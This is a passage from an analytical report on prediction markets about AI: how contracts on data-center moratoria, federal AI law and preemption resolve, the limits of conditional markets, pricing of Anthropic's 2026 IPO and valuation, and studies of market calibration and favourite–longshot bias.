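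New York was a harder case because its moratorium came from an executive order, not a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the order on 14 July, halting new hyperscale data centers for a year, according to Sataua (2026) in *‘New York will lead the way’*. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country, and anyone who had bought Yes as a bet on that event would have felt entitled to a payout. The order also applies only to projects that need more than 50 megawatts, not to all data centers, as Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Maine's bill had a similar size limit, so traders could have argued over it even if Mills had signed.

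New York's legislature had also passed a bill with a one-year moratorium on AI data centers, according to Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. If Hochul signed it, the contract would most naturally resolve Yes. As of 4 December it is unclear whether she has, so the outcome depends on a formality even though the pause is already in force in the state.

Texas's pause on grid approvals in August 2026 fits the contract's wording less well. The contract requires a bill that stops construction approvals, and a company that can't connect to the grid may still be allowed to build, perhaps using its own gas turbines for power. But a long wait for electricity could slow AI companies in adding computing power more than a county's building ban would.

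Separate contracts on state statutes, executive orders and local laws would avoid most of these disputes. They would also give readers more information, because a 90% price on the combined contract could mean either that a state is about to halt construction or that some city council will probably halt it for six weeks.

### What counts as regulating AI

Kalshi's contract on AI regulation becoming federal law has a clearer source. Under Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, only bills that the Library of Congress lists as law count. A bill must also restrict products that use large language models in at least one of four ways:

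- It forbids their creation.
- It limits how companies train them, for example by restricting the data or the number of parameters.
- It prevents their use for certain purposes, such as dealing with customers or acting on the web.
- It stops US citizens from using foreign products of this kind, or stops US companies from selling theirs abroad.

These categories leave out much of what people mean by AI regulation. The main AI safety bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would set rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that followed these rules could still train and sell any model, so the bill as described fits none of the four categories. Congress could therefore pass its most important AI law to date and the contract on AI regulation could still resolve No. The same law would probably count under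 the RAND question, which includes mandatory transparency standards.

A minor law could have the opposite result. If Congress barred chatbots from handling claims in a single federal program, Yes holders would have a good case, because the law would prevent the use of chatbots for a certain purpose. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI, is a less clear case. It restricts what people may do with a model's output, not the model itself. According to RAND's background text, the act doesn't directly regulate AI systems. That is why it didn't make the 1% forecast badly wrong.

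The export clause may be tested before the end of the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. No is the better reading, because the clause covers AI software and products and chips are hardware, though a Yes holder could argue that developers who can't rent chips face a limit on how they train models. Kalshi's terms also contain a drafting slip, since they state that "an introduced bill" with certain export provisions would qualify, while the contract is supposed to pay only when a bill becomes law.

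The White House accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't count either, because it is voluntary and Congress never voted on it. Excluding it seems right for a contract on regulation. Excluding the government's 12 June order on Claude Fable 5 is more awkward, because the order stopped a US company from offering its model to foreigners, which is almost exactly what Kalshi's fourth category describes. The order doesn't count because it came from the executive branch. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses, doesn't count for the same reason.

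Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reported a Kalshi price of 32% in March. In May, a Polymarket contract on whether the US would enact an AI safety bill before 2027 was priced at 23%, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* Comparing the two prices can't show whether traders came to see legislation as less likely, because a chatbot restriction might satisfy only Kalshi's rules, while an audit law might satisfy only Polymarket's.

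### Federal preemption and the European delay

For more than a year, the main dispute over AI law in Washington has been about preemption, the use of federal law to override state AI laws. The House version of a 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A prediction market contract on whether the moratorium would become law would have been easy to resolve, since senators had to either keep the clause or remove it.

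Later attempts at preemption have been harder to fit into a contract. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so the event in a contract on a preemption law would not have happened yet.

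Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued but before any court ruled. The lawsuits may not have caused the change. If they did, the federal campaign achieved part of its aim in Colorado without any event that would settle a prediction market contract on preemption.

In Congress, the meaning of "preemption" has changed. A House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers in three areas. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. All three versions would preempt some state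 laws, so a trader who bought Yes on "federal preemption of state AI laws" in June, expecting Congress to free companies from strict state rules, could now win if Congress passes a law that leaves the strictest rules in place.

In a similar example from Europe, the EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A contract on whether the duties would apply on time would have had a clear answer, but one on whether the EU would "weaken" the AI Act would have been hard to settle, because the same amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery. A contract on whether the AI Act was in force would not have helped either, because it had been in force since 2024 while many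 of its duties had yet to begin.

### Few decision-makers and little money

Prediction markets work best when many people each know something that the others don't. At the last stage of a bill, the outcome depends mostly on one person's decision. Traders who study Newsom's speeches are all guessing at that decision from the same information, so adding more traders doesn't improve the forecast much. His staff know more, but they can't properly trade on it. Kalshi usually bans trading by employees of the agency whose records settle a contract, but this does little to prevent insider trading on the federal contract. That agency is the Library of Congress, whose staff record new laws but have no part in passing them.

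Political support can also change faster than traders expect. When four New Mexico legislators proposed a pause on large data centers in July 2026, colleagues told them the idea was "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A market price near zero would have fairly reflected informed opinion in the state capitol at the time. Deb Haaland adopted the idea in September during her campaign for governor, won the election, and has promised to order a pause on her first day in office.

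Haaland's order will come too late for any contract that ends in 2026, and the legislature doesn't meet until January. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November but won't take over until January, days after Kalshi's deadline. If the new majority passes an AI law in March, the 2026 contract will still have resolved No, and a reader who used its price to predict regulation will have missed a law passed only a few months after the deadline.

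Apart from SB 1047, few people have bet much on AI laws. Kalshi's 2025 contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*, drew $60,589. Its 2026 contract had drawn about $84,000 by early June, and Coinbase, which offers the same contract, showed $8 in trading over the previous 24 hours. By comparison, people had bet more than $2.4 million by January on whether the US would acquire Greenland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026).

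On Polymarket, the price of the contract on an AI safety bill fell seven points in a day in May, on a listed volume of $151.51. One person with $100 could have caused the fall, though Orrery's automatic commentary suggested that traders might be reacting to new information. The data-center contract was a little busier, with 260 traders and $38,162 in volume by June. Most of the May trades Struct lists were for less than $100, and the largest was for $311.

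### Passing a law and changing what companies do

A market can correctly forecast that a bill will pass without forecasting what the law will do. If Maine's legislators had exempted the project in Jay, Mills would have signed LD 307 and Kalshi's contract would have resolved to Yes, but the project at the centre of the dispute would have gone ahead. On the day of the veto, she signed another bill that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Losing a tax break might deter more construction than a temporary pause with an exemption, but the contract doesn't cover the tax bill.

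Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors of the proposed moratorium in New Mexico, worries that broader support will weaken the final rules. Some of the new supporters had backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. If she is right, a moratorium could become more likely to pass but less likely to have much effect, so a rising market price could accompany weaker rules than its first sponsors wanted.

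Policymakers want to know how a law would change outcomes, and a pair of conditional contracts seems to offer an answer. The first contract pays according to some outcome, such as the number of large AI training runs next year, if the law passes. If the law doesn't pass, the venue cancels all trades and returns the money. The second contract pays according to the same outcome if the law doesn't pass, and the venue cancels its trades if the law does. The difference between the two prices looks like the market's estimate of the law's effect.

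In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes using prediction markets to choose government policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare but don't choose policies. For each proposed policy, traders bet on future welfare if the government adopts it and if it doesn't. If market prices clearly imply that welfare would be higher with the policy, it becomes law. Hanson argues that democracies are reasonably good at finding out what people want but bad at finding out which policies will achieve it, while speculators have a financial reason to predict the effects of policies correctly.

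For AI policy, even choosing a measure of welfare would be difficult. Annual economic output would not reflect a small risk of catastrophe, and a measure that covered the next fifty years would make traders wait decades for their money. A more basic problem is that the difference between two conditional prices may not be the effect of a law.

### When an incident causes both

Suppose a proposed law would not affect how many large training runs companies carry out, and there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident before the vote. An incident would frighten legislators, raising the law's chance of passing from 20% to 80%. It would also frighten companies, reducing the number of large runs they carry out next year from 30 to 10. Each contract pays one cent per run.

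The probability that an incident occurs and the law then passes is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, and the probability that the law passes without an incident is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. The law therefore passes in 38% of cases, and 63% of those include an incident. If it passes, the expected number of runs is 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 30, or about 17.4. By the same method, if the law fails, the probability that an incident has occurred is only about 10%, and the expected number of runs is 28.1.

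The contracts should trade at about 17 and 28 cents. A newspaper could truthfully report that traders expect 11 fewer large training runs if the law passes, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the law prevents 11 runs, when it prevents none. The traders have made no mistake, because they are forecasting a world in which the law has passed, and in that world there has probably been an incident.

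The error can even reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose that the law adds three runs, perhaps because companies had feared something stricter. The first price rises to 20.4 cents, which is still 7.7 below the second. In general,

difference in prices = effect of the law + difference that would have existed anyway,

which here is −7.7 = 3 − 10.7. Traders set only the figure on the left. An outsider who wants the effect of the law has to find the last term somewhere else.

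One remedy is to look at the prices immediately before the vote, when everyone knows whether an incident has happened. Both contracts in the first example then trade at 10 cents if it has and 30 cents if it hasn't, so the false effect disappears. This works as long as traders know everything relevant that the decision-makers know. A president who has read a classified report on an AI system may sign a bill for reasons that traders can only guess at, and traders then learn something from his signature about the danger as well as about the law.

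Venues could also list separate contracts for each case, such as "the law passes after an incident" and "the law passes without one". That would account for incidents, provided somebody can define them in advance, but a recession or a change of government could also affect both the law and the companies. Each added condition spreads traders across more contracts. In the example, the law has only a 6% chance of failing despite an incident, so a trader who bets on that case has a 94% chance of getting her money back and earning nothing for her research.

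Randomising some decisions is the most reliable remedy. Suppose a government commits to deciding 5% of such cases by coin toss, and the contracts count only if the coin decides. The toss is unrelated to incidents, so the chance of an incident is 30% whether the law passes or fails. Both contracts then trade at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30, or 24 cents, which correctly shows no effect. If the law adds three runs, the contract for the law passing trades at 27 cents and the other at 24.

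This works only if the contracts are limited to the coin tosses. If they also count the other 95% of decisions, almost all of the false effect remains. But with that limit, each contract has only a 2.5% chance of taking effect. A trader who buys one priced 10 cents too low can expect to earn a quarter of a cent, while tying up 24 cents for a year costs her 1.2 cents at an interest rate of 5%. She would do better not to trade unless the venue paid interest.

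Regulators could randomise small choices more easily than a legislature could randomise whether to regulate AI, which is unlikely to happen and which voters would have reason to oppose. For example, an agency with too few inspectors to audit every developer in the first year could draw lots to decide which to audit first. Traders could forecast the difference between the developers audited first and the rest, and the agency could measure it a year later. This comparison is impossible for a single law, which either passes or doesn't.

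Metaculus has tried conditional forecasts without money. In its conditional pairs, forecasters give the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't, and Metaculus annuls whichever half doesn't apply. Forecasters lose little by waiting, so a branch with a 6% chance deters them less than it deters traders. But the problem with incidents remains, because an honest and well-informed forecaster would give the same 17 and 28 runs as the market. Scoring doesn't reveal this problem either. If the law passes and companies carry out 17 runs, the forecast for that half was perfect, and nobody learns how many runs there would have been without the law.

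## Stock listings and valuations of AI companies

Bets on a stock listing are less open to dispute than bets on an AI law, because the exchange publishes the time and price of the first trade. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. By late October, traders could bet on the date of Anthropic's offering, the amount raised, the exchange, the lead bank and the company's value, and CNA reported a combined volume of tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares.

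### Whether and when

In early June 2026, traders gave OpenAI a 73% chance of listing by 31 December. By 26 June, after reports of a delay, they gave it 30%. OpenAI did delay, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027. The deadline is four weeks away. Anthropic took 24 days from its public filing to its first trade, and at that pace OpenAI would have to file publicly by 7 December to list in time. If it misses the deadline, the 73% and 30% forecasts will have squared errors of 0.533 and 0.090. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during the delay, so the delay was not a sign of weak technology.

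Traders correctly predicted that Anthropic would go public before OpenAI. McIntyre (2026), in *Anthropic Will Have IPO Before OpenAI Kalshi Says*, reported in mid-September that Kalshi's prices gave Anthropic a large lead.

Kalshi also had contracts on when Anthropic would announce an IPO. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026) reported that on 19 October they implied a 75% chance of an official announcement by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reported that a contract on an announcement by 1 November stood near zero for much of October. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The near-zero price was badly wrong if that counts as an announcement, but it may have been right if Kalshi requires something more formal. The meaning of "announce" is as unclear here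 as in the contracts on AGI.

The contracts on the listing date are easier to score. The prices below come from Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* on 5 November, two weeks before the listing.

| Anthropic lists by | Price of Yes | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | 9% | No | 0.008 |
| 19 November | 23% | Yes | 0.593 |
| 20 November | 42% | Yes | 0.336 |
| 30 November | 63% | Yes | 0.137 |
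| 31 December | 68% | Yes | 0.102 |

One event settled all five rows, so they are a single test. Traders predicted the date well but did less well on whether Anthropic would list at all. They gave a 68% chance of a listing in 2026, and the price passed half of that, 34%, between the contracts for 19 and 20 November. Their median date, assuming a 2026 listing, was therefore 20 November, one day after the actual listing. This accuracy is not very impressive, because Anthropic's plan for a mid-November debut was public. The 32% chance they gave to no listing in 2026 looks too high in hindsight, but the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on the day of these prices, and companies often postpone offerings when markets fall.

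The page also displayed 49% for both 23 and 24 November. For the 23rd, the best bid was 35 cents and the best ask was 62, so the 49% was just the middle of a 27-cent spread. Traders had put $6.5 million into the whole set of contracts, but only $13,030 into the one for the 23rd.

### From eight prices to a distribution

A set of contracts on adjacent valuation ranges, or brackets, gives a full probability distribution, as the FrontierMath thresholds do. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered eight outcomes, of which exactly one should pay. The prices on 4 November were as follows, with the bid calculated from the price of No.

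| Valuation | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Value assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 0.6¢ | 2.4¢ | 1.5% | $1.125 trillion |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1¢ | 7.8¢ | 6.5% | $1.375 trillion |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7¢ | 68.3¢ | 65.5% | $1.625 trillion |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15¢ | 21¢ | 18% | $1.875 trillion |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2¢ | 11.1¢ | 7.2% | $2.125 trillion |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3¢ | 0.6¢ | 0.5% | $2.375 trillion |
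| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.3% | $2.625 trillion |
| No IPO by the end of 2027 | 0.7¢ | 2.5¢ | 1.6% | none |

The midpoints for the eight outcomes add up to 101%, so they are nearly consistent. Nobody could profit from the extra percentage point, because buying all eight outcomes cost $1.14 for a guaranteed $1 payout, and selling all eight brought in only 88 cents.

To get an average, assume that the valuation falls in the middle of whichever bracket wins. The lowest and highest brackets have no natural middle, so the table treats them as if they were as wide as the others. With p for a bracket's probability and v for its assumed value, and leaving out the case of no IPO,

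average = Σ(p × v) / Σp = 1.677 / 0.993, or about $1.69 trillion.

The average depends on the assumption that the valuation falls at the midpoint of its bracket. It would be $1.56 trillion if the valuation always fell at the bottom of its bracket and $1.81 trillion if it always fell at the top, and the bracket prices can't narrow this range. They do show how confident traders were, which the average alone does not. The standard deviation was about $0.2 trillion, and the chance of a valuation above $2 trillion was about 8%.

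### Four brackets that could have won

It is hard to judge whether $1.69 trillion was a good forecast because "IPO valuation" is ambiguous. It could mean the value at the offer price or at the first day's close, and it could count only existing shares or also include employees' options and restricted shares (the "fully diluted" value). *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German site AktienCheck, equates a value of $1.25–1.50 trillion for the outstanding shares with a price of about $95 to $114 per share, which implies about 13.2 billion outstanding shares.

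| Way of measuring | Value | Bracket | Price on 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, outstanding shares | about $1.09 trillion | Below $1.25 trillion | 1.5% |
| Offer price, fully diluted | about $1.5 trillion | On the line between two | 6.5% or 65.5% |
| Closing price, outstanding shares | about $1.28 trillion | $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6.5% |
| Closing price, fully diluted | $1.75–1.8 trillion | $1.75–2.00 trillion, or just below | 18% or 65.5% |

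The forecast was therefore between about 6% too low and 55% too high. As of 4 December 2026, it is unclear which bracket Polymarket paid out on.

Polymarket's separate contracts on closing market capitalization had better rules. The rules, which Struct reproduces, define it as the number of outstanding shares multiplied by the closing price on the first day of trading. The $1.25–1.50 trillion bracket won, but the bracket below would have won if the closing price had been just over $2 lower. On the morning of the listing, traders gave the winning bracket about a 51% chance, in a market with more than $13 million in volume.

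The favoured valuation was $1.50–1.75 trillion in the first market on 4 November and $1.25–1.50 trillion in the second market two weeks later. The second range corresponds to a closing price of $95 to $114, which gives a fully diluted value of roughly $1.7 to $2.1 trillion. If traders in the first market had the fully diluted value in mind, as news reports of the time suggest, expectations rose between the two dates even though the favoured range was lower.

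The busy market agreed closely with a thinly traded one on the closing share price. In the thin market, where at most $85,000 was traded, the prices were 22% for $90–100, 35% for $100–110 and 22% for $110–120. Counting half of the first range, all of the second and 40% of the third gives 54.8 points for a close between $95 and $114. Since all the prices added up to 106%, that is a probability of 52%, compared with 51% in the busy market. The thin market's prices were still not good forecasts. Traders gave only 22% to the range in which the shares closed and 15% to the range in which they opened. Their average forecast for the close was also about $6 above their average for the open. If share buyers had expected that rise, they would have bid more at the opening.

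Professional investors' estimates changed even more than the traders' did. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers estimated fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4–1.5 trillion later that month, and $1.2–1.3 trillion after the fall on 5 November. The offer then valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The bracket traders seem to have forecast better, but prospective buyers have a reason to understate their estimates in order to lower the price, while Polymarket traders gain nothing by doing so.

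### Futures without an end date

Before a company lists, traders can also bet on its value through a perpetual future, a contract that tracks a price, has no expiry date and gives the holder no share in the company. A buyer (the "long" side) gains when the price rises, and a seller (the "short" side) gains when it falls. To keep the contract near the price it tracks, one side makes regular funding payments to the other. In the usual design, longs pay shorts when the contract trades above that price, which encourages selling, and shorts pay longs when it trades below it.

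Funding payments work well for contracts on listed shares, which have a public price. A private company has no public share price, so the venue has to use a substitute, such as the valuation in the latest funding round or the contract's own recent average price. Traders can then push the contract's price far from any sensible value before the funding payments pull it back.

Most traders also use leverage, putting up only part of the money. UA.News' *Crypto traders value Anthropic 5% below first Nasdaq close* reports that after Anthropic's first day, the largest position in one perpetual was a $30 million short, opened at $102.36 with six times leverage. The trader had put up about $5 million. A 10% fall in the price would earn about $3 million, or 60% of that stake, while a rise to about $119 would wipe it out. Venues automatically close such positions before the stake runs out, and these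 forced trades move the price even when traders' views of the company haven't changed.

A minute before Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, this perpetual traded near $111. Its 24-hour volume was about $1.7 billion, far more than that of any event contract on the listing. The forecast was very accurate but had almost no lead time. Nasdaq had been publishing indications of the opening price for hours, so the traders were probably following the exchange. Earlier that day, a similar contract on Polymarket had stood at $104.08. *Anthropic Aktie* warned that SpaceX had opened 13% below its own contract in June, but Anthropic opened 7% above the Polymarket price.

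Which shares to count is also a problem for these contracts. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a play-money copy of another future, showed $1,739 billion on 18 November. Shorts were paying longs 0.022% an hour, or about half a percent a day, to bet against that figure, and two commenters thought the figure made no sense. It was within about 1% of Anthropic's fully diluted value at the next day's close, but 36% above the value of the outstanding shares.

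### The Pentagon's designation as a test

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American firm. Astral Codex Ten used market prices to estimate the damage to Anthropic. This is a simple event study, which compares prices shortly before and after news and treats the change as the market's estimate of the news's effect.

A perpetual on the trading site Ventuals, due to settle at the IPO, fell 14%, from about $550 billion to $475 billion, and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%. Astral Codex Ten concluded from the perpetual that there had been no effect, and thought the Polymarket contract supported the same conclusion.

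The Polymarket price recovered only half of its loss, and the implied chance of missing $500 billion rose from 10% to 17%. Both prices can still be accurate, because the perpetual roughly tracks the average outcome, while the Polymarket contract depends on the bad outcomes. Suppose the designation added a 7% chance that Anthropic's value would halve to $275 billion, while good publicity otherwise raised its value to $571 billion. The average would still be about $550 billion (0.07 × 275 + 0.93 × 571), but the company would be a riskier investment.

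The $75 billion fall could mean that traders expected a certain loss of that size or saw a one-in-six chance of losing $450 billion, and the second fits the facts better. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had written that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That could have crippled the company, because Amazon and Microsoft are military contractors and supply it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the label covered only the use of Claude on military contract work. If traders came to accept that reading over the weekend, they would have thought the larger loss less likely, and the price should have recovered.

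Other explanations fit the same prices. Traders gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court, so they may have thought it harmful but temporary. They may also have expected new customers to make up for the lost contracts, which Astral Codex Ten estimated at about a tenth of Anthropic's business. Claude had risen from 120th place in Apple's App Store in January to first that weekend. In that case the designation did real harm, but the publicity offset it in the price. Or the fall may have come mostly from forced sales by overleveraged traders, with the price rebounding once those sales ended.

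An event study would address some of this by subtracting the change in a comparable company that the news didn't affect. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but it had just signed a similar contract with the Pentagon and stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble. Because the dispute was public, the price before the announcement may already have reflected some of the damage. The recovery is evidence that traders soon stopped expecting the designation to ruin Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the designation did no damage.

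Anthropic's later fortunes are consistent with that conclusion, though the company might have been worth more without the designation. It raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May, nearly twice the Polymarket threshold, and listed in November, when it was worth two to three times the February forecast of $550 billion. The $75 billion move that traders had debated in February was small compared with that error.

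### Profit, appetite and progress

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Gulf News attributes much of that revenue to customers who use its models for coding. Traders in February had evidently not expected so much demand. A valuation can therefore reflect that AI has become more useful, at least to people who pay for it.

The share price mixes this with other things. In the simplest model, a company's value is

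V = D / (r − g),

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, g is its growth rate and r is the return that investors demand. A payout of $52.5 billion that grows by 4% a year is worth $1.75 trillion if investors demand 7%. If they demand 8%, it is worth $1.31 trillion, a quarter less, although nobody has changed their view of AI. A payout of that size is also less than a two-thousandth of the world's yearly output. So a valuation of $1.75 trillion requires an extremely successful company, but it doesn't require AGI.

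Anthropic's fully diluted value fell from about $2 trillion at the opening of its first trading day to $1.75 trillion at the close, although its Claude model had not changed. Some buyers had little interest in the company's prospects. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever an index contains, would take up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. One analyst in the article called the week "a referendum on AI", while another thought that some buyers simply didn't want to miss out. Sam Grelck of Truist, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), more accurately described the offering as a sign of investors' appetite for AI rather than a verdict on it. Truist also found that more than half of 32 very large IPOs lost at least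 50% at some point in their first year, and a company's technology rarely deteriorates that quickly.

AI companies' profits can fall while their models improve. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models, and a price war would give more people better AI but leave less profit for shareholders. Share prices reflect safety even less than they reflect capability. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks" to society, but shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the company's valuation would not account for most of the harm from a catastrophe. Pausing training to fix a dangerous model could lower the share price while making the public safer.

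A valuation also can't show when investors expect a company to succeed. If they demand an 8% annual return, $100 billion of profit in 2030 is worth as much to them today as $216 billion in 2040, so the same share price could reflect a modest success soon or a much larger one ten years later.

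## How accurate the prices have been and who uses them

The outcome of a single market, such as one on a listing or a veto, can't show whether its price was accurate. In Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus measured accuracy across many markets on questions that might matter to people who don't bet. He started with every Kalshi and Polymarket market from January 2024 to 8 March 2026 and a sample of older Kalshi markets, about 194,000 in all. He then removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency, weather, entertainment and share prices, which left 13,500.

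His company's AI tools then sorted these markets by how a reader might use them: watching a risk, interpreting news, anticipating policy, checking leaders' claims, or learning something new, such as when an AI milestone will arrive. He kept 6,797 markets as potentially useful, of which 5,703 had resolved. He used the Brier score and a measure of calibration error to compare outcomes with the midpoint between the bid and ask prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market ended.

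### More money, sometimes more accuracy

Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. This was true on both venues, and also among markets he had judged useless. In shorter markets, he found no statistically significant link between volume and accuracy. He suggests that the most popular topics may attract poorly informed traders first and experts only later, or that high volume sometimes comes from very few people.

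Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has since slipped slightly, though the decline is small enough to be due to chance. Useful markets drew $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and about $466 million a month in early 2026, while the median volume per market fell from $81,000 to $42,000.

If volume matters mainly in long markets, several of the longest AI contracts are at a disadvantage because they are thinly traded. By June 2026, Kalshi's contract on federal AI regulation and Polymarket's on an AGI announcement had each drawn only about $80,000 in trades. Both were still above the median for useful markets, so most of the others had even less.

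The study has some weaknesses. Its author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, and he ends it by predicting that people will soon prefer to ask Claude about the future. His firm's tools also helped decide which markets counted as useful, and another researcher might have chosen differently. The link between trading volume and accuracy doesn't prove that adding money to a market improves its forecast, because popular questions may be easier.

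The stall since early 2025 could also come partly from how the study built its sample. The study dates markets by when they opened, and it could score a market that opened late in 2025 only if that market had resolved by March 2026. The newest scored markets are therefore mostly short, while the older ones include many that ran for a year or more.

### Long shots

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) checked the calibration of 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as the close approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. This pattern, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little, is called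 the favourite–longshot bias.

The losses make the forecasts look worse than they are. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, even though the price is only two percentage points too high.

On Polymarket, the size of the favorite–longshot bias depends on how researchers average the contracts. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated what buyers would have earned by holding contracts costing less than 10 cents until they resolved.

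| Subject | Return if each contract counts equally | Return if each dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | −6.3% | −19.3% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Sport | +2.4% | +18.1% |
| Technology | −20.7% | −18.9% |

Technology is the category closest to AI, but it also covers many other subjects. It has 3,656 resolved contracts, and the 95% confidence interval for its return per dollar runs from a 42% loss to a 4% gain. If the loss were about 20%, a technology contract priced at 5 cents would win roughly 4% of the time. That error of one percentage point matters to a trader but is almost negligible for someone using the price as a forecast.

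The results also depend on how related contracts are weighted. A Polymarket event, such as a question about which company will have the best model, often contains a separate contract for each possible answer. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted each event equally, however many contracts it contained, bets on long shots across all subjects made a profit of 4.1%. The worst long shots tended to be in events with many contracts.

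### Prices too close to 50%

Calibration also varies with the subject and the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 to estimate how prices should be adjusted to match outcomes. The adjustment has the form

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Here p is the price and P is the share of events at that price that happen. If a is zero and b is one, prices are perfectly calibrated. If b is above one, prices are too close to 50%, so likely events happen more often than their prices imply and unlikely events less often.

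On Kalshi, the average b was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month before the end. If a is zero, b = 1.32 means that a price of 80% corresponds to a probability of 86%, and a price of 20% to a probability of 14%. The cost of tying up money until a distant deadline could explain part of the difference. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. For example, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the end corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices in the last two days were too far from 50%.

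For political contracts more than a month from the end, b was 1.73. Applying this to Kalshi's March 2026 price of 32% for a federal law on AI gives about 21%. This correction is rough because it leaves out a, and because many of the political contracts used to estimate b were about elections, where traders may make different mistakes than they do about bills in Congress. Le has no separate category for AI or technology.

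Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in political contracts, too small to distinguish from zero. They counted each contract equally and used only prices from the last ten days, while Le included prices from months earlier, when the bias was usually stronger.

Prices were not always more accurate for larger trades or in more heavily traded markets. In Kalshi's political markets, Le estimated b at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so the larger trades took place at less accurate prices. The estimate of this gap on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on. Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in the fifth of Kalshi contracts with the least volume, but among the rest, bias did not fall steadily as volume rose. On Polymarket, bets on long shots lost 29% in the quarter of cases with the most earlier trading and between 4% and 7% in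 the other three quarters.

### The missing record on AI

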